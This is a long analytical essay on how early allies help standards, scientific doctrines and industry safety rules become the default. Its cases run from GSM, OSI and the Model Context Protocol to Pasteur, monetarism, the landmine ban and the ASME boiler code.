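The firms are identical, so suppose they follow the same strategy. Each must then act somewhat unpredictably, because a firm that was sure its rival would insist would give way, and a firm that was sure its rival would give way would insist. If neither firm can gain by changing its odds, the results are:

| | Committee | Market | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decision in any round | 34% | 69% | 73% |
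| Chance that the outcome is a single standard | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| Expected payoff for each firm | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.97 |

Agreement is slow in the committee because each firm gives way only 21 percent of the time. In the market, each firm adopts 44 percent of the time, so both adopt at once in about a fifth of rounds. The mixed system lets an impatient firm end a deadlock by itself. This sometimes leads to incompatible choices, but here the benefit of saving time slightly outweighs the harm. If incompatible technologies were worth less than 1, firms would act alone less often. Farrell and Saloner likewise found that the mixed system is more like a committee when coordination matters more relative to conflict.

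Both technologies are equally good in this example, so delay achieves nothing. In practice, the firm with the better technology may hold out longer, in which case delay helps to select it. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, modelled this trade-off and found that either an immediate random choice or a war of attrition can be the better method. Letting a neutral party break deadlocks often works better than both.

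Committee members often have a stake in incompatible designs before the committee first meets. Committees can avoid this by starting before firms have invested in products. But firms have little reason to contribute technology that has no commercial use yet, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories. A committee can also agree on part of a standard and leave the disputed parts as options for each manufacturer.

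The contest over 56k modems was a case of the mixed system, since both camps sold incompatible modems while they negotiated. According to Simcoe and Watson, neither design took a clear lead, partly because small internet providers competing in the same area tended to divide about equally between the two to set themselves apart. Slow sales then put pressure on the committee to agree. Existing owners could upgrade their modems to the compromise standard with new software. Simcoe and Watson call this episode fragmentation, because a few sponsors were each trying to win, and they reserve "splintering" for many separate, uncoordinated choices.

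### How commercial stakes slow a committee

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the standards that run the Internet. Anyone can submit a draft. A working group then has to reach "rough consensus", which means that, in its chair's judgement, well over half of the active participants support the draft. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010 manuscript, final version 2012), Simcoe measured how long this took in a sample of 2,601 drafts that engineers submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Those that became Proposed Standards, the first level of official endorsement, took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision.

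Simcoe measured commercial interest by what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that belonged to companies in the year before a draft arrived. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent in 2001.

Groups with many companies might be slow only because they handle more complicated technology. To check this, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing. These go through the same process, often in the same working group, but no company gains much by blocking them. They took 595 days on average, and took no longer when more companies participated. Relative to these documents, standards took 7.8 days longer for each additional percentage point of private-sector participation. The 30-point rise in participation during the 1990s therefore added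 about eight months to the time a standard took.

The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for authors who might have moved controversial proposals out of the standards process. The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were bringing out new products, and smaller for the older protocols underneath.

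In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because the proposals improve while the committee waits. Delay becomes excessive only when members want different technologies and can't compensate each other without losing value. Suppose that if the committee adopted a proposal now, its sponsor would gain 6 and a rival would lose 4. If the sponsor paid the rival 5 in cash, both would be better off. But committees usually discourage cash payments, so the sponsor must offer technical changes. If these are worth only half as much to the rival as the sponsor gives up, the sponsor would have to give up 8 to gain 6, so it prefers to wait. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because these authors had less to trade.

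Simcoe's comparison with unendorsed documents is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees down. But Simcoe measured the time to agreement, not whether anyone used the resulting standards. The IETF's main protocols had also become the default before it slowed down, so the delays didn't stop them from being adopted.

### GSM: an early agreement that held

In the early 1980s most European countries had incompatible mobile phone networks, so a car phone usually stopped working at the border. In 1982 the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a committee to design a common system. GSM took its name from this committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile. According to *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (Dupuis, 2007), operators from 13 countries worked on the system together for the next five years. They expected a single digital standard to make equipment cheaper and let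 customers use their phones abroad.

In February 1987 the committee met in Madeira to choose the basic radio technology. Most delegations wanted a narrowband design, but France and Germany had backed a wideband one that their manufacturers were developing. Ministers from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom settled the dispute in favour of narrowband in Bonn that May. Their agreement also called for commercial service in all four countries by 1991 (Science Museum, *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*). The ministers were hardly neutral, but they broke a deadlock that the committee couldn't, as a neutral party does in Farrell and Simcoe's model.

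On 7 September 1987, fifteen operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen. According to *All agreed*, a history by Ericsson, one of the main equipment makers, each operator undertook to use the common standard in its next network and to open that network in 1991. These commitments gave manufacturers a market and a date they could plan for. The operators also agreed to coordinate when they would buy equipment, how they would number phones and how they would charge one another.

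The European Community had already reserved radio spectrum for the new system that June. The *Council Directive* (EUR-Lex) required member states to set aside two bands exclusively for the pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991. They also had to plan for it to take over wider bands as demand grew, and the directive treated full occupation of those bands within ten years as realistic. Rival digital systems couldn't use the reserved frequencies, regardless of their quality.

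The operators then signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988, according to Hillebrand's *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (2007). They missed the 1991 date, and the first commercial networks opened in 1992. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* lists 13 networks on air by the end of that year. By the end of 1993, 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the memorandum, and by 1995 GSM had more than 10 million subscribers, according to Ericsson's *GSM changes everything*. In 2007 the GSMA, the association that grew out of the memorandum, reported that its industry served more than 2.5 billion people (*Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old*).

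The coalition probably caused much of this, at least in Europe. Its members were nearly all of the region's operators, most of them state monopolies, and their governments controlled the spectrum, so nobody else could have built a competing network on any scale. The operators already wanted a common system before they signed the memorandum, but it solved the problem of going first. An operator that ordered GSM equipment alone in 1988 would have paid high prices for a system its neighbours might never use.

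The case is less clear outside Europe, where operators were free to choose. Many joined GSM when it already had a large market and several competing suppliers, which fits the idea that Europe's early commitment attracted later adopters. But GSM was also one of the first digital systems available. In the United States, where the government let operators pick their own technology, GSM shared the market with CDMA and a different form of TDMA.

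### OSI: an early agreement that failed

In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of protocols (rules for exchanging data) that would let computers from any manufacturer communicate. Most networks then ran on proprietary designs, such as IBM's Systems Network Architecture. In 1984 ISO published OSI's general model, which divides the work of a network into seven layers, from the physical cable up to the application.

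OSI had more powerful allies than almost any earlier standard. Telephone administrations around the world helped develop it. Manufacturers in Europe, Japan and the United States formed consortia to promote OSI and test products, and General Motors based its factory networks on it. The European Community told public bodies to specify standards like OSI when they bought computer systems. In 1988 the American government issued a rule requiring federal agencies to ask for OSI in new networks from August 1990. Even the US Defense Department, which had funded the rival TCP/IP protocols, planned to move to OSI.

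Meanwhile, people were using TCP/IP. The Defense Department's research network, ARPANET, switched to it on 1 January 1983. Later that year, the University of California, Berkeley, released a version of Unix with TCP/IP built in, and universities could get the source code cheaply. Makers of Unix workstations, including Sun, shipped the protocols with their machines. The National Science Foundation then chose TCP/IP for the network it was building between American universities. The Internet grew from about 2,000 computers in October 1985 to about 313,000 five years later. According to Simcoe, TCP/IP became the de facto standard in the early 1990s. The American government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

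One explanation is that OSI's committees contained too many conflicting interests. Telephone administrations wanted a network to set up a path before sending any data, as it would for a phone call. Many computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data separately, as TCP/IP does. OSI allowed both and offered five classes of protocol for the layer above. Two products could therefore each conform to OSI and still be unable to communicate, which defeated much of the purpose of a compatibility standard. Farrell and Simcoe describe this kind of compromise, in which a committee avoids deadlock by leaving options open.

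The slow pace of standardization explains less of OSI's failure to become the default than one might expect. ISO had approved most of the core protocols by the end of 1988, when the Internet had fewer than 100,000 computers and almost all of the world's eventual users had yet to choose a standard. But people who wanted to connect computers of different makes could already use TCP/IP, while OSI products were still scarce and expensive.

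Working software was therefore a large advantage, but it can't fully explain why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI. By the late 1980s programmers could also get a free package called ISODE, which ran OSI's upper layers on top of a TCP/IP network. Anyone who installed it could use OSI applications, but had few people to use them with. TCP/IP already had a network worth joining. It also worked over almost any physical network, so an organisation could connect to the Internet and keep its existing systems. Farrell and Simcoe suggest for this reason that TCP/IP acts partly as a converter.

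The American government supported both OSI and TCP/IP, backing OSI mainly with purchasing rules and TCP/IP mainly with money for networks that people used. It paid for TCP/IP's design, the Berkeley software and the network that connected the universities. This funding complicates some accounts that present the outcome as a victory of the market over governments.

Those purchasing rules were weak commitments, because federal agencies could apply for waivers and didn't have to use the OSI software they bought. IBM could endorse OSI and go on selling its own network design to its existing customers. Some allies did commit themselves. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), for example, rebuilt its network products around OSI at great expense, but one manufacturer's investment was of little use when its customers had nobody to connect to.

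Critics also thought OSI was too complicated, which may be true, but no OSI network grew large enough for a fair comparison. Parts of the work were good enough to survive. Web browsers still check a site's identity with certificates in a format that came from OSI's directory standards. In 1992 the Internet's leadership proposed replacing its main addressing protocol, which was running out of addresses, with the OSI equivalent. Engineers in the IETF revolted and later designed a replacement themselves. One of them, David Clark, said they believed in "rough consensus and running code". Technical merit was probably not their only concern, because by then they also had a network to protect and didn't want a rival body's design at its centre.

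The most convincing explanation for TCP/IP's success over OSI is that OSI's supporters had mostly promised to adopt it later, while each new TCP/IP user made the Internet more useful straight away.

### The Model Context Protocol

An AI model can't search a company's files or send a message unless other software connects it to the right program. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of application and tool, so five AI applications and 100 tools could require 500 connectors. If they all use the same protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 105.

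Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. Each tool has a server that lists what the tool can do. An AI application, such as a chatbot, reads the list and passes it to the model. When the model calls a tool, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Anthropic published the protocol under an open licence, with programming kits and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services. It also built support into its desktop application, so developers could try MCP on the day it was released.

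OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google did so in April. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which manages many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Anthropic then counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main programming kits. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the number of developers is much smaller. But by then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude could all use MCP.

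OpenAI and Google adopted MCP even though a competitor, Anthropic, designed it. In Simcoe and Watson's terms, the private benefit of winning was small and the benefit of a common standard was large. Anthropic charged no royalties, and the companies competed mainly on the quality of their models. A better supply of tools made every model more useful. OpenAI also didn't have to give up anything to support MCP. It kept its own format for its models' tool requests and added MCP as another way to reach tools.

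In 2023 OpenAI launched plugins, its own design for connecting outside services to ChatGPT, and it closed them the following year. A plugin could reach only ChatGPT's users, whereas an MCP server could work with any application that supported the protocol. By March 2025 developers had written many MCP servers, and OpenAI could offer them to its customers with little programming. These developers were MCP's early coalition, and as complementors they probably influenced OpenAI more than an endorsement from another AI company would have.

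Anthropic's two largest rivals had announced their support within five months of MCP's release. Simcoe's average of 774 days isn't directly comparable, since it covers the drafting of a standard and not its adoption. But Anthropic avoided a long negotiation by publishing a design first and changing it later. The drawback was that MCP had no standard way for a server on the Internet to check who was connecting to it until the developers added one in March 2025.

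Companies have since released protocols for related purposes:

| Protocol | Sponsor and release date | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM, March 2025 | Letting AI agents work with one another |
| Agent2Agent | Google, April 2025 | Letting AI agents work with one another |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, September 2025 | Authorising payments that agents make |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | Letting people buy from merchants through an agent |

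Google presented Agent2Agent as a complement to MCP because it connects agents to one another rather than to tools. But Agent2Agent competed with IBM's protocol. Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's team merged its work into it that August. The two commercial protocols also overlap, but agreement on one may be harder because a company that controls how agents pay could earn money from each purchase, and so would have more to gain from winning.

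MCP's position is less secure than its adoption figures suggest. Tool descriptions take up part of the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and some developers prefer to let agents write code or run ordinary command-line programs instead. A developer can switch to these methods one tool at a time without waiting for others. MCP is a default standard, but there is little evidence yet that developers are locked into it.

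### Why two agreements held and one didn't

Unlike MCP, GSM had no usable implementation at the beginning. When the operators signed their memorandum, they had tested prototypes, but nobody had completed the detailed specifications. An early agreement can therefore hold without working technology. The operators' commitments made up for its absence, because manufacturers could invest in products that didn't exist yet if they knew who would buy them and when.

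The Model Context Protocol didn't need its allies to commit to using it by a fixed date. OpenAI and Google could have dropped it at any time, but they had little reason to, because it was immediately useful and easy to keep supporting. By contrast, users of the OSI networking standards had to wait for products, and OSI's allies hadn't promised to use those products by a fixed date.

The standards also differed in how hard they were to adopt. A software company could add MCP in days or weeks and keep its existing systems. A GSM network was very expensive, but operators were going to need digital networks anyway, and the agreement made the equipment cheaper. An organisation that adopted OSI usually had to replace a working network or run a second one beside it, for benefits that depended on others adopting it too.

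Three cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters, particularly since the coalitions differed in other ways. For example, GSM's operators faced almost no competition at home, while OSI's backers competed with one another and with TCP/IP. But the cases are evidence against the idea that the larger or earlier coalition wins. OSI's coalition was far larger than the group of universities and researchers who first used TCP/IP, and governments had joined it before most organisations had chosen a network.

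All of these standards concern technical interoperability, the ability of systems to connect. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from regulatory interoperability, which means consistent rules across countries and organisations. Rules for AI have not converged the way connectors for tools have. The paper describes so many overlapping laws, standards and codes of conduct that companies are unsure which to follow. Binding commitments matter more for safety standards, which usually impose a burden on their adopters. Some industries' safety rules eventually became law.

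## How doctrines win their early allies

A doctor who rejects a new theory of disease can go on working as before, unlike a company that rejects the default compatibility standard. An advocate of a new doctrine therefore has to persuade people, and a good argument is often not enough. Several sociologists have found that advocates win allies by showing each group that the doctrine solves a problem the group already has.

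### Callon's four steps

The French sociologist Michel Callon called this process translation in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986). He followed three researchers who wanted to farm scallops in the Bay of St Brieuc, in Brittany, where heavy fishing was depleting the stock. In Japan they had seen scallop larvae attach to netted collectors in the sea and grow there, safe from predators. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same.

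Callon divides the researchers' campaign into four steps. In the first, which he calls problematisation, they defined the problem so that everyone else needed their project. Fishermen wanted an income in future years, and other scientists wanted to know more about the species. The researchers argued that both groups first had to find out whether the larvae attached themselves. Callon calls this question an obligatory passage point because the others had to answer it to reach their own goals.

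The next step was interessement, in which advocates draw potential allies away from competing plans. The researchers met with the fishermen's representatives, showed them graphs of the declining stock and described the Japanese results. In enrolment, each group accepts a role, sometimes after bargaining. Other scientists agreed that the larvae attached themselves, provided the three researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted it. The fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion. Finally, in mobilisation, a few people come to speak for many. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, the three researchers spoke for a whole fishing community and a whole species on the basis of a few delegates and about a hundred larvae.

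The alliance then failed. In later years the collectors stayed empty. The scallops from the first experiment grew in a protected area until one Christmas Eve, when a crowd of fishermen dredged them up. Their delegates had endorsed a long-term plan, but the fishermen themselves had never committed to it.

Callon deliberately describes the scallops in the same terms as the people, as allies who later defected. The wording is odd, but the point is sensible, because the plan depended both on what the fishermen wanted and on how the larvae behaved, which persuasion could not change.

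### Pasteur and the hygienists

In *The Pasteurization of France*, Bruno Latour (1988) used the idea of translation to explain why Louis Pasteur's work on microbes won support so quickly. He read fifty years of the *Revue Scientifique*, a general science weekly, along with the journal of the Institut Pasteur and a journal for private physicians.

Pasteur's most important early allies were the hygienists, reformers who wanted to improve public health by cleaning up towns, housing and water. Their movement was already large before Pasteur studied human disease, and few people disputed their aim. France had just lost a war with Prussia, and writers of all kinds were calling for a healthier population.

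But the hygienists couldn't tell which of their measures mattered. Disease seemed to come from the soil, the air, crowding, diet or almost anything else, and it came and went for no visible reason. One congress in 1876 discussed water, gymnastics, women's work, saving habits, alcoholism and working-class housing. The hygienists struggled to persuade governments to pay for any of it, because they recommended so much and epidemics returned anyway. Latour compares them to an army spread thinly along a long frontier.

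A simple theory of contagion didn't help hygienists, since any of them could name many people who had been exposed to a disease and stayed well. *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (Latour, 1999) describes how Pasteur explained this variation in the case of anthrax, a disease that killed cattle and sheep. His team first worked on a farm and learned what farmers and vets already knew, for example that a field could infect animals after years of causing no trouble. The bacterium's long-lived spores, which Robert Koch had described, accounted for this. Pasteur then grew the bacterium in Paris and infected animals with it. His laboratory also learned to weaken microbes, and animals that had received a weakened strain could survive a full-strength one.

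Pasteur could now make a disease milder or more severe at will. This greatly interested the hygienists, who had been trying to work out why epidemics varied with climate, crowding and poverty. In Callon's terms, Pasteur had made his laboratory an obligatory passage point for anyone who wanted to control epidemics. In 1881 he tested his anthrax vaccine in public on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, under conditions he had negotiated with local agricultural interests. The vaccinated sheep survived and the others died.

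The hygienists could keep their old programme and focus on the parts that would stop a particular microbe. In 1884, for example, a doctor named Fuchs wrote about an eye infection of newborn babies which, according to statistics of the time, caused 30 percent of cases of blindness from birth. Fuchs found that the babies caught gonorrhoea bacteria from their mothers, through the eyelashes, where doctors had previously suspected bright light, cold and jaundice. At one German hospital, treating the eyes with silver nitrate reduced the infection from 12.3 percent of babies to zero. In the same year an investigator traced a cholera outbreak in a Normandy harbour to one sailor's laundry. His sister had emptied the washing water into a steep street, and seven people living along it died.

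Many of Pasteur's allies claimed more than his evidence supported. After Pouilly-le-Fort, the physiologist Charles Richet wrote that anthrax would soon be a thing of the past. Koch and a conservative French physician named Peter objected that Pasteur was generalising from a few cases. Koch pointed out that a result in one species or disease might not hold in another. They were right about the evidence, but Latour found no other important opponents in the *Revue*.

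Other groups responded to the same research very differently:

| Group | What it wanted | What research on microbes offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygienists | Public money and a way to choose between measures | Specific routes of infection to block | Adopted it almost at once |
| Army doctors | Fewer deaths in barracks and on campaign | Ways to prevent epidemics among men under orders | Adopted it from about 1881 |
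| Private physicians | Paying patients who trusted them | At first, fewer patients and a duty to report them; from 1894, a treatment for diphtheria | Held out until 1894–95 |

The army had an obvious reason to be interested in a doctrine that promised to prevent disease. An army doctor reported that 5,000 of the 24,000 men on an expedition to Madagascar had died, mostly from fever. Private physicians had little use for the doctrine because they earned their living from sick people. Reformers also wanted them to report contagious patients to the authorities, which would have meant breaking patients' confidences.

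In 1894 Émile Roux of the Institut Pasteur announced good results with a serum for children who already had diphtheria. Physicians could use it to do their existing job better. At first they complained that each case would require two trips to the Institut, one to deliver a sample and another to collect the serum. By January 1895 their main complaint was how badly the Institut organised the supply.

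The hygienists probably sped up the acceptance of Pasteur's ideas in France, but it is doubtful that they decided the outcome, because bacteriology also became the default in Britain and Germany, where Pasteur was one important researcher among several. The alliance had more influence on who got the credit. In France, people came to credit Pasteur with much of what the hygienists had done, although Latour argues that the hygienists would have built drains and supplied clean water without any theory of microbes. Max von Pettenkofer, who was sceptical of the theory, did so in Munich.

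### When a movement succeeds

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross tried to work out when such campaigns succeed. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, study organised efforts to change a field against its prevailing views. An interview by Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four propositions. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status members of a field are unhappy with its main tendencies. It is more likely to succeed if:

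- it can get jobs, research money and prestige for its members;
- it has places, such as university departments, where members can spend time with potential recruits;
- its members present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people in the field.

Monetarism fits all four propositions. Monetarists held that growth in the money supply is the main cause of inflation, so a central bank should keep that growth slow and steady. Most economists of the 1950s followed John Maynard Keynes and paid more attention to government spending and taxes. Milton Friedman, the leading monetarist, was a professor at the University of Chicago and had already won one of the profession's main prizes. His workshop on money and banking trained a generation of doctoral students. In 1963 he and Anna Schwartz published *A Monetary History of the United States*, which blamed the Federal Reserve for letting the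 money supply fall by about a third during the Great Depression. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose research director had once taught Friedman, supplied data and sympathetic studies. Friedman also had a simple message for people outside the profession, that "inflation is always and everywhere a monetary phenomenon".

The movement had all of this by the late 1960s, and most central banks still ignored its advice. In December 1967 Friedman predicted that governments could not keep unemployment low for long by accepting some inflation. Workers would come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, so prices would have to rise faster and faster to keep unemployment low. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, which the standard theory had trouble explaining. West Germany's central bank announced a target for money growth in December 1974.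 The Federal Reserve began trying to control the money supply more directly in October 1979, and Margaret Thatcher's government published its own targets in 1980.

In *The Keynesian Revolution and the Monetarist Counter-Revolution* (1971), the economist Harry Johnson argued that a new economic doctrine needs a serious social problem that the established one can't solve. He expected monetarism to fade because he thought inflation troubled people less than mass unemployment. Within four years American inflation had passed 12 percent. That undercut his forecast, because inflation had become the kind of problem he said a new doctrine needs.

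The early network mattered because officials who wanted an alternative found one ready, with data, trained economists and a rule to follow. But the network did not cause the crisis, and Friedman had made a prediction that came true. It is hard to say how much of monetarism's success came from its allies and how much from being right about something important.

Monetarism's main rule succeeded only briefly. American inflation fell from over 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983, though with a severe recession. Meanwhile, the relationship between the money supply and spending became too unstable to guide policy. The Federal Reserve stopped relying on its main monetary target in 1982, and Britain abandoned its own in the mid-1980s. Many central banks later chose to target inflation itself, keeping the monetarist idea that controlling inflation is a central bank's job but not the method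 of targeting the money supply.

### Norms between states

Governments adopt doctrines too. Scholars of international relations call them norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes a life cycle for norms that starts with norm entrepreneurs, people who believe in a cause and try to persuade governments to support it. If enough governments agree, others join in a cascade, partly to look respectable. Eventually the norm becomes a habit that officials follow without discussing it. Many norms never reach the cascade.

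Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. This is not far from the 25 percent in Centola and colleagues' experiment on committed minorities, but that figure covers only people who never gave up, while Finnemore and Sikkink count every state that has joined. They add that some states matter more than others, because a norm can't achieve its purpose without the states whose behaviour it is meant to change.

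Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel landmines gave different audiences different reasons to back it, which is translation in Callon's sense. Six organisations started an international campaign in 1992 and presented mines as a humanitarian problem, because mines go on killing civilians long after a war ends. For military audiences, the Red Cross published a study in 1996 arguing that mines were less useful in battle than armies assumed.

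The United Nations talks on mines worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty negotiated outside those talks. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban. Britain and France, which had both produced mines, began supporting it at about that time. When the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, the other negotiators refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

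These figures fit the life cycle, but they are weak evidence of a cascade. Axworthy had set the signing date more than a year earlier, so signatures would have jumped in December 1997 regardless of what had persuaded each government. Many of the states that signed had few mines or little need for them, so the easiest allies may have joined first.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the mine ban treaty. The treaty still led its members to destroy tens of millions of stored mines, and it almost ended the open trade in them. But it could not restrain the powers outside it, and Russia laid mines on a large scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave. The early coalition had made the ban the default for most of the world in about five years, but the ban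 remained unsafe for a country whose likely enemy had stayed out.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

If early allies help a doctrine become the default, the people who already lead a field should be able to slow the doctrine's replacement. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, and compared about 3,000 of these scientists' small research fields with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived.

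After a scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more than they otherwise would have. Their extra papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most of the increase came from people new to the field rather than from the scientist's established rivals.

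When they died, few of the scientists were editing a journal, sitting on a grant panel, or otherwise able to block outsiders directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they expected a poor reception. Even after a scientist's death, outsiders were less likely to enter the field if the scientist's close collaborators still had influence over journals and funding, or if the people in the field were closely connected.

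This is better evidence than a case history, because the date of an early death has little to do with how promising a field's new ideas are. But an average rise of 8 percent is modest. The study also measured papers and citations, so we can't learn from it how often the newcomers replaced the field's accepted views.

### Do these accounts start from the winners?

Historians mostly write about doctrines that succeeded, and every successful doctrine had allies. If the failures recruited allies just as skilfully, recruitment doesn't explain success. Callon's scallop case partly addresses this, because the project failed despite a well-run campaign. Frickel and Gross discuss negative as well as positive cases, but they chose them to illustrate a theory rather than to test it on a fair sample. Frickel seems to accept this limitation. He told Muehlhauser that case studies by design do not produce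 generalisable knowledge, and that he would like more comparisons across disciplines, countries and periods. The study of scientists' deaths avoids the bias towards successful doctrines because it starts from the deaths rather than from the ideas that won.

Critics also say these accounts neglect evidence and merit. Latour does so on purpose, and counts his explanation as a failure if it has to use words such as "proof" or "efficacy". He argues that hygienists, army doctors and private physicians all had access to the same results but reacted differently, so the results alone can't explain when each group joined.

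That is a fair reply, but his best example is ambiguous, because the diphtheria serum both suited the physicians' business and came with unusually strong evidence. Roux reported that deaths among diphtheria patients at a Paris children's hospital had roughly halved. The physicians may have changed their minds for either reason, or both.

Merit matters more to whether a doctrine lasts. When Koch announced a treatment for tuberculosis, patients came from all over Europe. By Latour's own account, they trusted him much as the French trusted Pasteur. But the treatment didn't work, and Koch had to withdraw it. Pasteur's followers also did much better against some diseases than others, though they had the same allies for each. By 1893 they had a serum for tetanus, but typhus baffled them so much that one writer in the *Revue* wondered about the influence of the stars.

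Frickel thinks new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and that the winners are those whose supporters organise. His example is climate change in the United States, where an organised movement blocked policies to reduce emissions even though scientists had good data. The example also shows the limits of organising, because the movement delayed laws but did not change what most climate scientists concluded.

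Allies probably have the most influence when results are slow to appear or hard to interpret. A physician could see within days whether a child with diphtheria was recovering, but central bankers needed several years and a deep recession to learn that their monetary targets were unreliable.

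## What happened when industries agreed on their own safety rules

A company that adopts a costly safety standard can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, much as the private physicians who resisted Pasteur's doctrine stood to lose patients because of it. But one company's accident can also lead to lawsuits, boycotts and new laws that affect its whole industry, so competitors have some reason to make one another safer.

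Whether an industry's early safety rule became the default is a separate question from whether it improved safety. A rule that is very easy to follow could become the default without making anyone safer.

### Why a safety rule doesn't spread by itself

Suppose ten companies own one chemical plant each, and each plant has a 2 percent chance of a major accident in any year. Following a safety rule costs a company 1 a year and cuts its plant's chance to 1 percent. An accident costs the plant's owner 50 and each other company 20, because the public blames the whole industry.

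A company that follows the rule saves itself 0.5 a year on average, which is less than the 1 a year the rule costs. It also saves the other nine companies 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total. If all ten follow the rule, each is 1.3 a year better off than if none do. But any one company could gain another 0.5 a year by ignoring it.

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, each adoption makes the next one more attractive. Here a company loses 0.5 by following the rule whether or not the others do, so adoption doesn't grow without further persuasion. If the companies that follow the rule must also raise their prices, a holdout can take customers from all of them, and following the rule becomes less attractive as it spreads.

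A penalty of more than 0.5 would solve the problem, but if inspectors catch only one offender in five, it has to be more than 2.5. A large company may not need a penalty. If one company owned four of the ten plants, following the rule at any one of them would save it 1.1, because a violation there would also harm its other three.

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems for an industry association that sets its own rules. Careless companies may join to hide among careful ones (adverse selection), members may take the credit for joining and skip the work (moral hazard), and companies that stay out still benefit if the industry's reputation improves (free riding). Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public already considered untrustworthy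 or inherently unsafe.

### Steam boilers

In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history of boiler inspection in California, puts the number of violent boiler explosions in the early 1900s at 300 to 400 a year. Boiler accidents of all kinds killed 400 to 500 people a year.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company drew up boiler standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later, according to a timeline by the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. This voluntary agreement evidently wasn't enough, because after the Brockton explosion Massachusetts appointed a board that published legally binding rules in 1908. Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own rules, and a boiler that was legal in one state could be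 illegal in another.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. Its members included manufacturers, boiler users, professors and an insurance engineer. They drew on the Massachusetts rules and published their code in 1915, in an edition dated 1914. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* reports that most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law.

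California was among the first to adopt the rules, which took effect there in January 1917. The state's manufacturers had worried that larger eastern companies would take over the market once everyone built to the same rules. But according to Cook, the leading Californian manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost. Wartime demand probably explains some of the increase.

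By 1921, seven of the eight states in a table that Cook reproduces applied the ASME code to new boilers, and the eighth, Massachusetts, still used its own rules. The Massachusetts rules came first, but they did not become the national default. The ASME code replaced them elsewhere and kept much of their content.

The boiler code spread partly because it also worked as a compatibility standard. A manufacturer that followed it could sell the same boiler in every state that had adopted it, so each adoption made the code more useful to manufacturers and a more obvious choice for the next state. Because the law covered all new boilers for ordinary industrial use, a manufacturer couldn't undercut its rivals by ignoring the code.

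Some states also committed to following later versions of the ASME code. A 1939 Maryland law, in *The Annotated Code of the Public General Laws of Maryland* (Maryland State Archives, 1939), required officials to follow the code as nearly as possible, including its amendments. The engineers on ASME's committee could therefore change the rules in Maryland without another vote there.

Insurers did much of the enforcement. In California, an insurance company's inspection took the place of the state's. Hartford's inspectors examined the inside of boilers 393,900 times in 1920. They found 23,063 dangerous defects and judged 1,139 boilers uninsurable. The company had a strong reason to look carefully, since it would pay for an explosion. But insurance can also make owners careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only if their inspections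 and conditions outweigh this effect. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

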